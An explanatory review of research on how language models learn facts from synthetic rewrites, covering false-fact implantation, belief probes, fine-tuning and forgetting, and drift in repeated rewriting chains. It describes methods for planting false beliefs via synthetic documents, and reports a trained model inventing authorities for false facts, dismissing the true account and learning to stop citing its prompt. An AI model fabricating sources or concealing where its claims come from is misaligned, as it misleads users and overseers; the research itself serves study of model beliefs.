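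With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution 59.0% of the time, while three smaller models showed no preference for it. No model preferred it when the errors followed one consistent false rule. Models also showed no preference for original Wikipedia paragraphs over versions in which a fixed set of swaps turned every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". After training on equal amounts of original and altered text, they assigned the original a higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

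Krestnikov also tested text in which 80% of the solutions were wrong, the same share as in the last two rows of the table. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one received 36.1% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the training text, while the four errors averaged at most 16% each. When a consistent false rule produced 80% of the solutions, models gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 90% of pairs. The two results come from different set-ups, so their sizes aren't directly comparable, but both agree with the table's predictions.

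In a further experiment, Krestnikov varied how easily a model could predict which error would appear. In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct solution received 54% to 57% when the errors were random, but only 43% to 45% when a single digit in the problem determined the error. The drop might mean the models had learned the errors, or only that they had become less sure of the correct solution. If predictable errors are harder to filter out, self-generated rewrites could make the problem worse, because a model can probably predict its own mistakes better than another writer's.

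In one exception to the pattern, a false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, and the 86-million-parameter model still slightly preferred the correct version, at 55.6%. Krestnikov can't explain why this rule had a different effect from the others.

Two other studies suggest that agreement within the training data affects what a model learns. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined wrong answers that a model gives with more confidence than its average correct answer. In experiments on synthetic data, this problem got worse both when more of the training data was wrong and when the errors were more consistent. In *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), models trained on conflicting facts favoured formal, well-spelled text and, more generally, text with features that signal agreement with most of the data. A model writes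 its mistakes as fluently as everything else, so both tendencies would favour false rewrites if they outnumbered the correct ones.

Krestnikov's models started untrained, so they had no prior bias towards either the correct solutions or the errors. A model that learns from its own rewrites has already been trained, and that training may bias it towards the errors in those rewrites.

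## Which wins when a document contradicts what the model already believes?

Suppose every rewrite of the ferry passage accurately says that the boat sails only in winter, but the model initially predicts that lake ferries run in summer. After training on the rewrites, it might answer "winter" or still answer "summer". It might also answer "winter" to a direct question but recommend the ferry to someone planning a July holiday.

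Most of the evidence comes from experiments that deliberately taught models false facts. A false fact that contradicts earlier training creates much the same difficulty as a surprising true one, and researchers know in advance what the model would otherwise answer. The model usually adopts the new fact, as long as it trains on enough text that states it and the fact isn't absurd. But the model can also keep the old belief, and its answers about other things can get worse.

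### Teaching a model to bake at 450°F

*Believe It or Not* reports the most thorough of these experiments. The researchers picked 24 false facts and, in most of their tests, trained a fresh copy of Llama 3.3 70B on one fact at a time. One false fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F.

For each fact, the researchers started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true, including reasons and consequences. A writer model, usually Claude 3.5 Haiku, listed kinds of documents that world might contain, such as textbooks and news articles. It then generated ideas for specific documents of each kind and wrote them, and the drafts went through a round of criticism and revision. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, for roughly $80 per fact. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, because models trained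 only on the synthetic documents tended to bring up the false fact when answering unrelated questions.

Revision helped most when it made the documents match the description more closely or state the fact more directly. Making them more realistic helped much less. Because the researchers made sure that the documents supported the fact, the experiments test how well a model learns from such documents, not how faithfully it rewrites them. A model restating a surprising recipe without such checks might change 450°F back to 350°F, and the study can't show how often that would happen.

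Models also saw a great deal of text about each false fact, and typically began to adopt it after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. EntiGraph's rewrites come to about 1.7 million tokens per article, but they cover many facts, so a surprising detail in an ordinary article would be repeated much less. However, a true detail that fits the rest of the article may also need less repetition.

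### Three tests of belief

A model can repeat a sentence without using the fact in it, so the researchers looked for more than repetition. They compared the trained models with an unmodified model given a persuasive prompt, and with models in which they had directly edited selected weights.

They tested whether the models would use a false fact when a question didn't mention it. For example, they asked the cake models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The trained models and the prompted one used most of the false facts in tasks like these, but the models with edited weights rarely did.

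The variety of the documents made a large difference. In one comparison, the researchers kept the number of texts at 40,000 but replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of the original description. The models trained on paraphrases did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. A model that learned the ferry passage this way might answer that the ferry runs in winter and still plan a July crossing.

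The researchers tested how firmly the models held a belief by telling them that their training had included something false and asking them to answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find errors in a text that stated the belief, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against them over four turns of conversation. The trained models mostly kept the belief unless it was very implausible, but the prompted model often gave it up.

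More reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, which reasons at length before it answers, switched between the document's claim and its earlier belief partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one answer it wrote that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F, so it could recall the old belief but didn't use it.

The remaining test used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and sort statements into true and false. Ordinary probes classed most of the implanted facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes specifically to find the false ones. The results depended on how plausible the facts were:

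| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the strict probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event the training data covers | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
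| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

Detection by the probes doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a fact. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have detected traces of that.

### How much the prior matters

The gravity example is the clearest case in which neither belief won outright. The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it.

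The researchers also measured the prior directly by giving the model multiple-choice questions before training and recording how much probability it assigned to the false answers. On most of their tests, this probability predicted how strongly the model would believe each fact after training, accounting for roughly 60% of the variation among the 24 facts (*r²* near 0.6). Implausible facts also needed more varied text. With the same amount of training, belief in one egregious fact fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones.

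Warnings had surprisingly little effect. In one experiment, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This weakened belief only in the egregious facts. Training failed for all the facts only when it used chats that told the model to pretend the fact was true.

High scores on events that happened after the model's original training data ends are weak evidence of learning, because the model often agreed with the false version before it was trained on the documents. The researchers had picked surprising real events, so it was quite plausible that they hadn't happened. The scoring also compared only the true and false versions, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either. A model that compromised on 400°F might therefore not show up in the results.

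A model's behaviour may also overstate how fully it has adopted a new belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that a model trained on synthetic documents may be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that such documents could predictably steer what a model learned from later training when they added a new association. They could not do so when they had to override an existing one, even though the model seemed to hold the new belief.

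### Accepting a fact from the prompt

Models can struggle to use a new fact that contradicts what they have stored, even when the fact is in the prompt. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), fine-tuning raised accuracy to about 90% when a premise in the prompt only added information. When the premise contradicted the models' stored knowledge, their answers sometimes followed the premise and sometimes the stored knowledge, and accuracy stayed near the 50% baseline, improving only slightly with fine-tuning.

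Sutradhar and Roger tried to train models to accept such facts. They put a false fact in a marked slot in the prompt, followed by a document that assumed the fact was true, and trained Qwen3-8B to predict the document. After doing this with many facts, they filled the slot with false facts that the model had never trained on and asked questions about them. An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. By this measure, belief rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

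Some of that rise comes from the model no longer mentioning the prompt. In a smaller experiment, the original model acted on the false fact in 30% of its answers, and did so without citing the prompt in 8%. After training on 40 facts with 500 documents each, those figures rose to 57% and 32%. The model acted on the false fact more often, and was less likely to cite the prompt when it did.

These beliefs were weaker than those of models trained on documents about the particular fact, and the model gave them up more often when a user objected. It did worst on egregious facts and on events after its training data ended, which it tended to attribute to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to penalise any mention of the prompt, which raised the scores further. They acknowledge that this could have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without changing how much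 it believed the fact.

A model trained this way might rewrite documents more faithfully, since it would be less inclined to correct surprising statements. Sutradhar and Roger didn't test that, and some of the model's answers give reason to doubt it. The model invented authorities to support the false facts and dismissed the true account as outdated. Doing either in a rewrite would add claims that the source document doesn't support.

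### New facts at the expense of old ones

Earlier research suggested that fine-tuning was a poor way to teach a model facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) collected 170 answers from Google's PaLM 2 to each question in a large set and classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

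The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. As it did learn them, it got worse at answering other questions, including many it had previously answered correctly. A simple formula fits the results well:

*test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U*

*K* is the share of the whole training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer in training, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. If half of the training set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6% on the test, while a model that has learned both halves should score about 36.4%.

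The damage came mostly from long training. When the researchers trained only on unknown facts and stopped at the best point, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions it had firmly known. After 50 passes through the training data, it correctly answered only 55.8% of them.

These results don't transfer directly to rewrites. Gekhman and colleagues taught each fact as one question and answer, repeated many times, and rewriting is meant to avoid that kind of repetition. Their unknown facts were also mostly obscure, such as the county in which a small place lies, and didn't contradict anything the model firmly believed. The line between known and unknown facts isn't sharp, either. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on medical terms and their identifiers, the best predictor of fast learning was whether the model already had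 some hidden knowledge of the pair, even if it couldn't reliably produce it.

Later work showed that a model can learn new facts without losing so many old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer models. As Qwen2.5-1.5B learned 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points from a peak of 93%. It didn't fall when the researchers trained only on known facts. When they added a penalty for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model, the drop shrank to about 2 points, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. They also call this self-distillation, but the earlier copy isn't given a document.

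Kaplan and colleagues also tested which new facts cause forgetting. They taught models invented facts about places whose names either resembled real ones or were random strings of characters. After learning that "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same kind of fact about random strings such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. The forgetting probably occurs because a model represents similar names in overlapping ways, so an adjustment for one also changes the others. If new facts caused forgetting by filling up the model's memory or by teaching it to guess, the random strings should have caused it too.

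### When a new fact turns up in other answers

A new fact can also spread into answers where it doesn't belong. For *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,320 short texts with the help of Google's Gemini, each built around one of 12 keywords. One text states that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. They trained a model on one text at a time, mixed in with other training data, and then had it complete sentences on related themes. After training on the text about joy, the model also described polluted water, sand and human skin as vermilion.

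They measured the spread by comparing the keyword's probability before and after training:

*spread = average of (probability after ÷ probability before)*

The average covers a range of sentences on the same theme as the keyword. The less the model had expected the keyword in its original text, the more the keyword spread to these sentences. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 spread noticeably, while more likely ones hardly spread. Three exposures to a text were enough to produce this pattern, which was much weaker when the text was only in the prompt.

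A large score doesn't always mean a visible problem. If a word's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the score is 100, but the word will still almost never appear. The spread was also much weaker on other themes, so "vermilion" rarely turned up in answers about countries or jobs. Still, the polluted water example shows that the effect can show up in the model's answers. A model that learns about the Halvern ferry's winter season might start giving answers in which other lake ferries stop for the summer, and a test with questions only about Halvern would miss this.

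Rewriting a text can reduce this spread. Sun and colleagues took the 48 texts that had spread most and had a model rewrite them to lead up to the surprising word in smaller steps. This cut the spread by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. In PaLM 2, ordinary paraphrases and added logical consequences helped less. But a model rewriting a fact to make it less surprising may add claims that the source doesn't contain. In the ferry example, it might add the explanation that the lake is too shallow in summer.

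Another remedy is to discard the largest 8% of the weight changes during training, which requires no change to the text. In PaLM 2, this reduced the spread by a median of 96%, again with little effect on learning. The researchers can't fully explain why it works.

Sutradhar and Roger found that training a model on documents about a single false fact also made it worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones.

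### The right award, the wrong year

Some wrong answers look like the model returning to what it already believed, but may have another cause. Lin and colleagues asked one of their Active Reading models who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. It answered Geoffrey Hinton, who won the award in a different year, according to the same source document.

Hinton is one of the most famous researchers in neural networks, so a model that had learned nothing from the document might well have guessed his name. But the model may equally have learned the list of winners and mixed up the years. The facts in such a list differ only in name and year, and the results with "Bergadena" and Milan suggest that facts this similar can interfere with each other. Similarly, in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, most wrong answers contained material from other facts the model had learned.

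A model can confuse two people even when it knows the fact that distinguishes them. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Across eight set-ups with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, the models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases, often despite answering correctly when asked about the deciding fact on its own. Hu and colleagues suggest that a stronger association with the wrong person overrides that fact. If so, prior knowledge and confusion between similar people can jointly cause an error, and a wrong answer doesn't show that the model failed to learn the fact.

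One name isn't enough to explain the error about the award, but many such answers could be. If the model is mixing up neighbouring facts, the answers should be other winners, including obscure ones, whereas drift toward its prior should produce mostly famous researchers, including some who never won.

Researchers could write an invented document so that mixing up its details and falling back on a prior belief produce different wrong answers. Suppose the ferry passage also described a second ferry that runs only on Tuesdays. A model that gives "only on Tuesdays" as Halvern's timetable has mixed up the two ferries, whereas the answer "in summer" would match its prior belief.

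The mistake about Hinton came from a run with poor scores, before Lin and colleagues had mixed in enough ordinary text to recover the lost accuracy. Accuracy recovered without extra training on the articles the test was based on, so the model had already seen those articles often enough. Something about the rest of its training had kept it from answering correctly.

### Learning the style before the facts

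The answer about the award was wrong, but it was a prominent researcher in the right field. Models tend to learn what a set of documents has in common before they learn the particular facts in each one.

Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, measured this with models fine-tuned on up to a million abstracts of biomedical papers. They had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts so that only the topic, only the style or only the facts changed. A casual version of one abstract begins "So, there's this thing called myeloid sarcoma". They compared the probabilities a model gave to the original and altered versions. For instance, if training raises the probability of the academic version relative to the casual one, the model has learned something about style.

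The models quickly learned to assign higher probability to biomedical topics and academic style. This effect was strongest at the start of a text, where training on 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts produced much of the change. The models learned more slowly to assign higher probability to correct facts than to altered ones, and this accounted for only a small part of the total change in probability.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) offers a mathematical reason in a simplified model of a network that learns *n* new facts at once. The internal representations of any two facts overlap by an amount *α*. The part of the error that is specific to one fact affects learning with a weight of 1/*n*, because that fact is only one of *n* in the training set. The part that all the facts share has a weight of about *α*, because training on any of them helps to correct it. The ratio of the two weights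 is

*α ÷ (1/n) = α × n*

With 1,000 facts and an overlap of 0.1, the network would learn the shared part about 100 times as fast.

If a model trains on a large collection of ferry timetables, it learns the style of a timetable from every document, but only a few list when the Halvern ferry runs. Partway through training, it could write a Halvern timetable with the wrong season, and a reader judging by the style would have no reason to doubt it.

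Adjusting only a small set of added weights, which developers often do to save computing power, may widen this gap. Zhang and Wu found that models could learn topic and style almost fully with less than 0.1% as many adjustable weights as in full fine-tuning, but that having so few made it harder to learn facts when there was a lot of training data. But in *Believe It or Not*, even the smallest possible set of added weights was enough to implant a false fact, though it took ten passes through the documents instead of one. Those models had to store only one fact and its supporting story, so the limit probably matters more for a long document full of separate facts.

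## Does repeated rewriting drift toward what the writer expects?

In most of the experiments so far, the writer worked directly from the source text. This is *parallel rewriting*, because no rewrite depends on another. In *serial rewriting*, the model makes each rewrite from the previous one, as Bartlett's participants did when they passed a story from person to person. A small change in one rewrite could grow along the chain, because later writers never see the original.

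### Why a chain ends at what people expect

Xu and Griffiths (2008), in *How memory biases affect information transmission*, worked out mathematically where a chain should end. They start with one person who sees a fish for a moment and then has to reproduce its width from memory. The person's impression of the width, *x*, contains random errors with a typical size of σₓ. The person also knows roughly how wide such fish are, with an average of μ₀ and a spread of σ₀. If both the errors and the widths follow a bell curve, the best estimate is

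*estimate = λ × x + (1 − λ) × μ₀, where λ = 1 ÷ (1 + σₓ² ÷ σ₀²)*

The weight λ is the share of the estimate that comes from what the person saw, and the rest comes from the prior. It is close to 1 when the impression is sharp or the person has only a vague idea of how wide the fish should be, and close to 0 when the impression is poor and the expectation is firm. If the errors are a third as large as the spread of widths, then σₓ² ÷ σ₀² is 1/9 and λ is 0.9.

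Leaning toward the average is sensible for someone who has to judge many fish, because it makes the estimates more accurate overall. But it distorts estimates of unusual fish the most. That tradeoff is bad for learning documents, since people often consult a document for facts they wouldn't have guessed.

In a chain, the next person sees the reproduction instead of the fish. Each step then multiplies the expected distance from μ₀ by λ, so after *n* steps

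*distance from μ₀ = λⁿ × starting distance*

Because λ is below 1, the distance shrinks toward zero. Individual reproductions still vary, but their average ends up at what the participants expected, whatever the first person saw.

Xu and Griffiths tested this with 46 people in two groups, who first learned to tell fish-farm fish from ocean fish. The farm fish were narrower on average for one group than for the other. Participants then saw a fish for half a second and adjusted a second fish to match it. The first person in each group saw 120 random widths, and each later person saw the previous person's reproductions. The researchers excluded ten people, mostly because they had not learned to tell the fish apart or had not done the task properly, which left 18 in each group.

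| Average width | Narrow-fish group | Wide-fish group |
|---|---|---|
| Farm fish in training | 3.66 cm | 4.72 cm |
| First person's reproductions | 4.22 cm | 4.21 cm |
| Last person's reproductions | 3.20 cm | 3.68 cm |

The chains separated in the predicted direction, but both ended below the averages from training. The participants may have expected narrower fish before they arrived. Xu and Griffiths checked this with 20 untrained people, whose reproductions averaged 3.43 cm although the starting fish averaged 4.19 cm.

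In another experiment, two groups of people, one trained on narrower fish than the other, unknowingly reproduced their own earlier reproductions. Each person produced three chains, which started from a narrow, a medium and a wide fish. For most people, the chains converged after about 20 of the 40 steps. The later reproductions averaged 3.32 cm in the group trained on narrower fish and 4.01 cm in the other group. This difference is better evidence of drift toward expectations than the convergence is, because the researchers excluded anyone whose chains did not converge.

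### Serial and parallel rewriting

Suppose a source text gives a figure of 100, the writer expects 60, and λ is 0.9. A single rewrite will give 96 on average, which is 36 away from the expected value instead of 40. The two designs then part ways:

| Rewrites made | Latest serial rewrite | Its distance from 60 | Average of parallel rewrites | Its distance from 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0 | 36.0 | 96.0 | 36.0 |
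| 5 | 83.6 | 23.6 | 96.0 | 36.0 |
| 10 | 73.9 | 13.9 | 96.0 | 36.0 |
| 50 | 60.2 | 0.2 | 96.0 | 36.0 |

In parallel rewriting, the bias stays as large as it was after the first step. If individual rewrites typically differ from 96 by 6 in either direction, the average of 100 rewrites will typically differ from it by only 0.6, but the shared bias of 4 will remain.

A model usually copies a fact or replaces it, and rarely makes a small change such as turning 100 into 96. Suppose a model changes "winter" to "summer" in 5% of its rewrites of the ferry passage, and would change "summer" to "winter" in only 1%. If it makes every rewrite from the original, 95% will have the season right, however many it makes. If it makes each rewrite from the previous one, the chance that the latest says winter falls to 62% after ten steps and eventually settles at 17%. That final level depends on the ratio of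 the two error rates, so most rewrites late in the chain can be wrong even when both rates are small.

A model with the source passage in its prompt can copy the figure exactly, which makes σₓ very small and pushes λ toward 1. At λ = 0.99, even ten serial steps would leave a distance of 36.2. A model in a serial chain can copy the text in its prompt just as well, but it can't restore anything an earlier writer lost. λ can also stay below 1 when the source is in the prompt. A vague sentence leaves room for interpretation, and Zahraei and colleagues found that models sometimes alter even a clear claim that they reject.

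Drift also depends on how a model chooses its answers. The usual proof that a chain converges to the prior assumes that each person picks at random from the plausible estimates, choosing likelier ones more often. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* relies on this assumption to measure a model's prior. The model's estimate generates the data for its next prompt, and after enough rounds the estimates should be samples from the prior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines whether models choose at random or settle on one answer. The difference could matter a lot for a fact like the ferry's season. A writer that always gives the most probable reading of a clear sentence would copy "winter" every time, so the chain would not drift.

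### Telephone games with earlier models

Researchers have run many such chains with language models, usually without training between steps. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 texts through chains of 50 steps, using six models now several generations old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. In each chain, the model either rephrased the text, took inspiration from it or continued it at every step. The researchers tracked the text's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity.

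For each of these properties, they fitted a straight line to the values at the start and end of the chains:

*final value = I + s × initial value*

Texts keep their initial differences if the slope *s* is 1, and all end up at the same value if it is 0. Perez and colleagues call the value toward which texts move an *attractor*. Its position is *I ÷ (1 − s)* and its strength is *1 − s*. In Xu and Griffiths's notation, *s* over 50 steps corresponds to λ⁵⁰, so a slope of 0.6 would mean a λ of about 0.99 at each step. A pull that weak would be very hard to notice in a single rewrite.

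Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. The pull was strongest when models continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it. The attractor's position depended on the model. For example, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them. We would expect this if each model moved texts toward its own prior, but Perez and colleagues avoid that interpretation because they don't want to assume that models have priors in the way people do. They also didn't check whether the facts changed, which can happen even when a text's tone and length stay the same.

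Acerbi and Stubbersfield, in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, studied which parts of a text survive repeated summarising. They gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT material from five experiments with people. ChatGPT summarised each text, then summarised its own summary, and then summarised that second summary.

The model kept a much larger share of statements about threats, such as a running shoe that could cause sprained ankles, than of other statements about the same product, a difference of 52 percentage points. It also favored social information over other information by 32 points, negative events over positive ones by 12, and details that fit gender stereotypes over those that didn't by 6. These differences reflect what the summaries left out, but the summaries also changed the meaning of ambiguous details. In one story, a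 man takes an old woman's bag, and the text leaves open whether he is helping her or robbing her. The summaries mostly interpreted such details negatively and stated the interpretation as fact.

Strange details can survive rewriting because they are striking. In two invented creation myths, ChatGPT was better at keeping a group of details that included biologically impossible events, such as hairs from a character's chin turning into spiders. Most of the changes also happened in the first summary, so the chain of summaries did not create these biases, and a single rewrite that shortens a text could have them too.

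### Do newer models still lose the facts?

Newer models can pass facts along almost perfectly when the task is to copy them. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, wrote work instructions that each contained twelve invented facts, such as a person's role or a deadline. A model restated the whole text six times, each time seeing only the previous version. DeepSeek-v4-flash kept at least 97.3% of the facts to the end, whatever format it used. When told to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, it kept all of them. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, kept between 61% and 82%.

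In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) got a very different result with Gemini 3.0 Flash. They asked it to share "the important parts" of a short news article with the next AI agent, and repeated this 100 times. On average, 8.8 of 26 details in the article survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number hardly changed. Names and places tended to survive, while percentages, quotations and hedges disappeared.

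The chains differed in length, but the instructions probably explain much of the gap. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeats an earlier experiment in which 15 agents were told to pass on a rumour "as accurately as possible", and compares it with chains without that instruction. It concludes that the original chains had high fidelity because of how the prompt was worded. A model's own judgement of what matters has more influence when it is told to select what to keep than when it is told to copy.

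Ghafouri and Ferrara also found the clearest signs of convergence. Their chains started from texts that differed in how certain they sounded, but ended at a similar, moderate level of confidence. Emotional texts became calmer, especially those with strong moral anger. This seems to conflict with ChatGPT's preference for negative events, although a summary can keep a bad event and describe it more mildly.

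Repeated rewriting can also make a text less ordinary. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item reported a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. In Llama 3.1 8B's version after 100 round trips through Thai, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a large rock hit it and caused an explosion. That story would have been hard to predict, so it looks more like accumulated misreadings than a return to a prior.

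The same study supports the point about choosing at random. With the randomness of Llama's output set almost to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, but at higher settings it kept falling. Stricter instructions also helped, and French caused much less damage than Thai.

Zeng's facts were arbitrary names and numbers, so the near-perfect scores don't show whether a strong model would preserve facts that contradict its expectations. Zeng also tested whether errors persist, using a program to replace one person's name with a wrong one halfway through some of the small model's chains. The wrong name was still there three steps later in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, and correct names survived about as well. The model couldn't tell which name was right because it no longer had the original.

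Even strong models make mistakes when each step requires them to reorganise the text. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it again. After 20 edits, the three best models of the time had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, scoring 96.8% after two edits and 80.9% after 20. If it had kept losing content at the initial rate, it would have finished at about 72%, so the damage slowed, perhaps because the most fragile details were already gone.

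*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) more directly compares serial rewriting with writing that has access to the original. Agents played small games with hidden rules, one attempt each, and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next agent. In the ordinary chain, each agent wrote its note from the previous note and its own attempt. In another version, the agent could also read the full record of every earlier attempt when writing its note, but the next agent still received only the note.

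With access to the record, at least the stronger models recovered 70% to 82% of what the chain had lost in the games where it lost most. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes contained 47% of the rules instead of 24%. Telling writers to cite evidence or revise the inherited note made little difference. Part of the benefit must come from seeing several attempts together, because some rules only become clear that way, whereas a document usually states its facts outright. Still, the result agrees with the arithmetic of the two designs, since summarising a summary did more damage than summarising once, and going back to the original prevented most of that damage.

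### When a model trains between the steps

In these chains, the model's weights never change. The process is closer to human learning if a model writes some text, another copy trains on it, and that copy writes the text for the next copy.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, used this design to test whether a model's tendencies grow stronger. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They first trained a model to have one of seven traits, such as a mystical tone, superstitious optimism or pessimism about Nvidia's shares. They then had it generate text and trained a fresh copy of the original model on that text. They repeated this for several cycles, and for 20 in one set of runs.

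The traits mostly faded or stayed level. In the experiments that used documents instead of chats, a trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth could also depend on small changes to the training set. In one chat experiment, superstitious optimism grew when the original training set had 24 examples but almost disappeared when it had 26. Models whose traits grew also tended to become incoherent, and one ended up answering almost entirely in emojis.

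Xu and Griffiths's theory predicts this fading, so it isn't evidence against drift. The original model showed little or no sign of these traits, so a copy that loses them is moving back toward its prior. The runs with more text per cycle kept the trait at a steadier level, which also fits the theory, because more examples give the learner less noisy information about what it has to learn and so raise λ. The comparison is loose, since the researchers measured a general manner or outlook, and a model could keep its mystical tone through 20 cycles and still lose a specific fact, such as the date of a ferry's last sailing.

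Traits grew more reliably when the researchers carried the weights forward each cycle and used direct preference optimisation, which trained the model to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. This rewards the model for moving further from where it began. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model.

### How model collapse differs from drift

The best-known result of repeated self-training is *model collapse*, in which a model trained on its own output, without enough fresh text, produces an ever narrower range of text. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a count of at least eight ways researchers have used the term, but the loss of rare material is central to most accounts.

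Chance alone can cause that loss, even if the model's beliefs about a topic don't bias what it writes. Suppose a model mentions a topic in one of every 1,000 passages on average, and the next model trains on 1,000 of them. There is a 37% chance that none of those passages mentions the topic. The next model then learns nothing about it from this text, and is less likely to write about it for the model after that.

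*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated self-training on OLMo-2, a family of open models. Some earlier studies had reported improvement and others collapse, but this one found only declines. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens of text, either freely or as a continuation of a few words from its original training data, and then trained on them. When the 7B model wrote freely, its average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.6, and its score on a set of factual questions fell from 29.0 to 26.0. Training on a billion tokens from an existing training corpus instead raised the average to 60.6, so the extra training itself did not cause the decline.

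These losses are modest after three billion tokens. The training text wasn't based on any particular document, so the model had nothing new to learn. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that successful self-training depends on people supplying outside information or guidance. Rewriting a document meets this condition, because the document supplies facts that the model doesn't have.

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, repeatedly trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on mixtures of Wikipedia text and its own continuations. Its answers to factual questions became less accurate while remaining fluent and confident, and this happened sooner when more of the text was synthetic. On the paper's example question, about religious movements in ancient India, the model began with a wrong answer and then learned the right one. With 25% synthetic text, it gave the right answer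 for several generations and then returned to its original mistake. With 100%, it was producing gibberish by generation 11. The return to the first answer looks like drift toward a prior, though one question isn't enough to establish that.

Collapse and drift on a document can also occur separately. A model that has learned the wrong season for the Halvern ferry may still write text as varied as before and answer every other question correctly. Benchmarks and measures of variety would miss the mistake, and only a comparison with the ferry passage would reveal it. The remedies also differ. Mixing in ordinary human writing can slow collapse, but it won't correct the ferry's season unless that writing includes something about the ferry.

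Filtering text for quality can also leave factual errors in place. Guo and colleagues trained models on their own text for ten generations, restarting from the same base model each time. The consistency with which sentences of similar meaning had similar structures rose for about three generations and then fell, so text can look better organised while collapse is under way. Keeping a random 70% of the passages did not prevent the fall, but keeping the 70% that scored best on tests of comprehension and coherence did. A clear, coherent passage that wrongly says the ferry runs in summer would still pass those tests.

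### Which design matches the usual practice?

Developers who teach a model a document usually make many parallel rewrites and then train once, as in EntiGraph and Active Reading. EntiGraph lists entities and Active Reading lists study strategies, which adds a short serial step, but in both methods the writer returns to the document afterwards. *Believe It or Not* also includes a serial step, in which drafts are revised.

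The first steps of a chain are therefore a better guide to these methods than the ends of long chains. They suggest that a strong model asked to restate everything will lose little, while one asked to summarise or select may lose a good deal immediately. Serial rewriting would become a concern if developers saved money by rewriting the rewrites of a long document, or if they asked a trained model to write more training text about a document it could no longer see.

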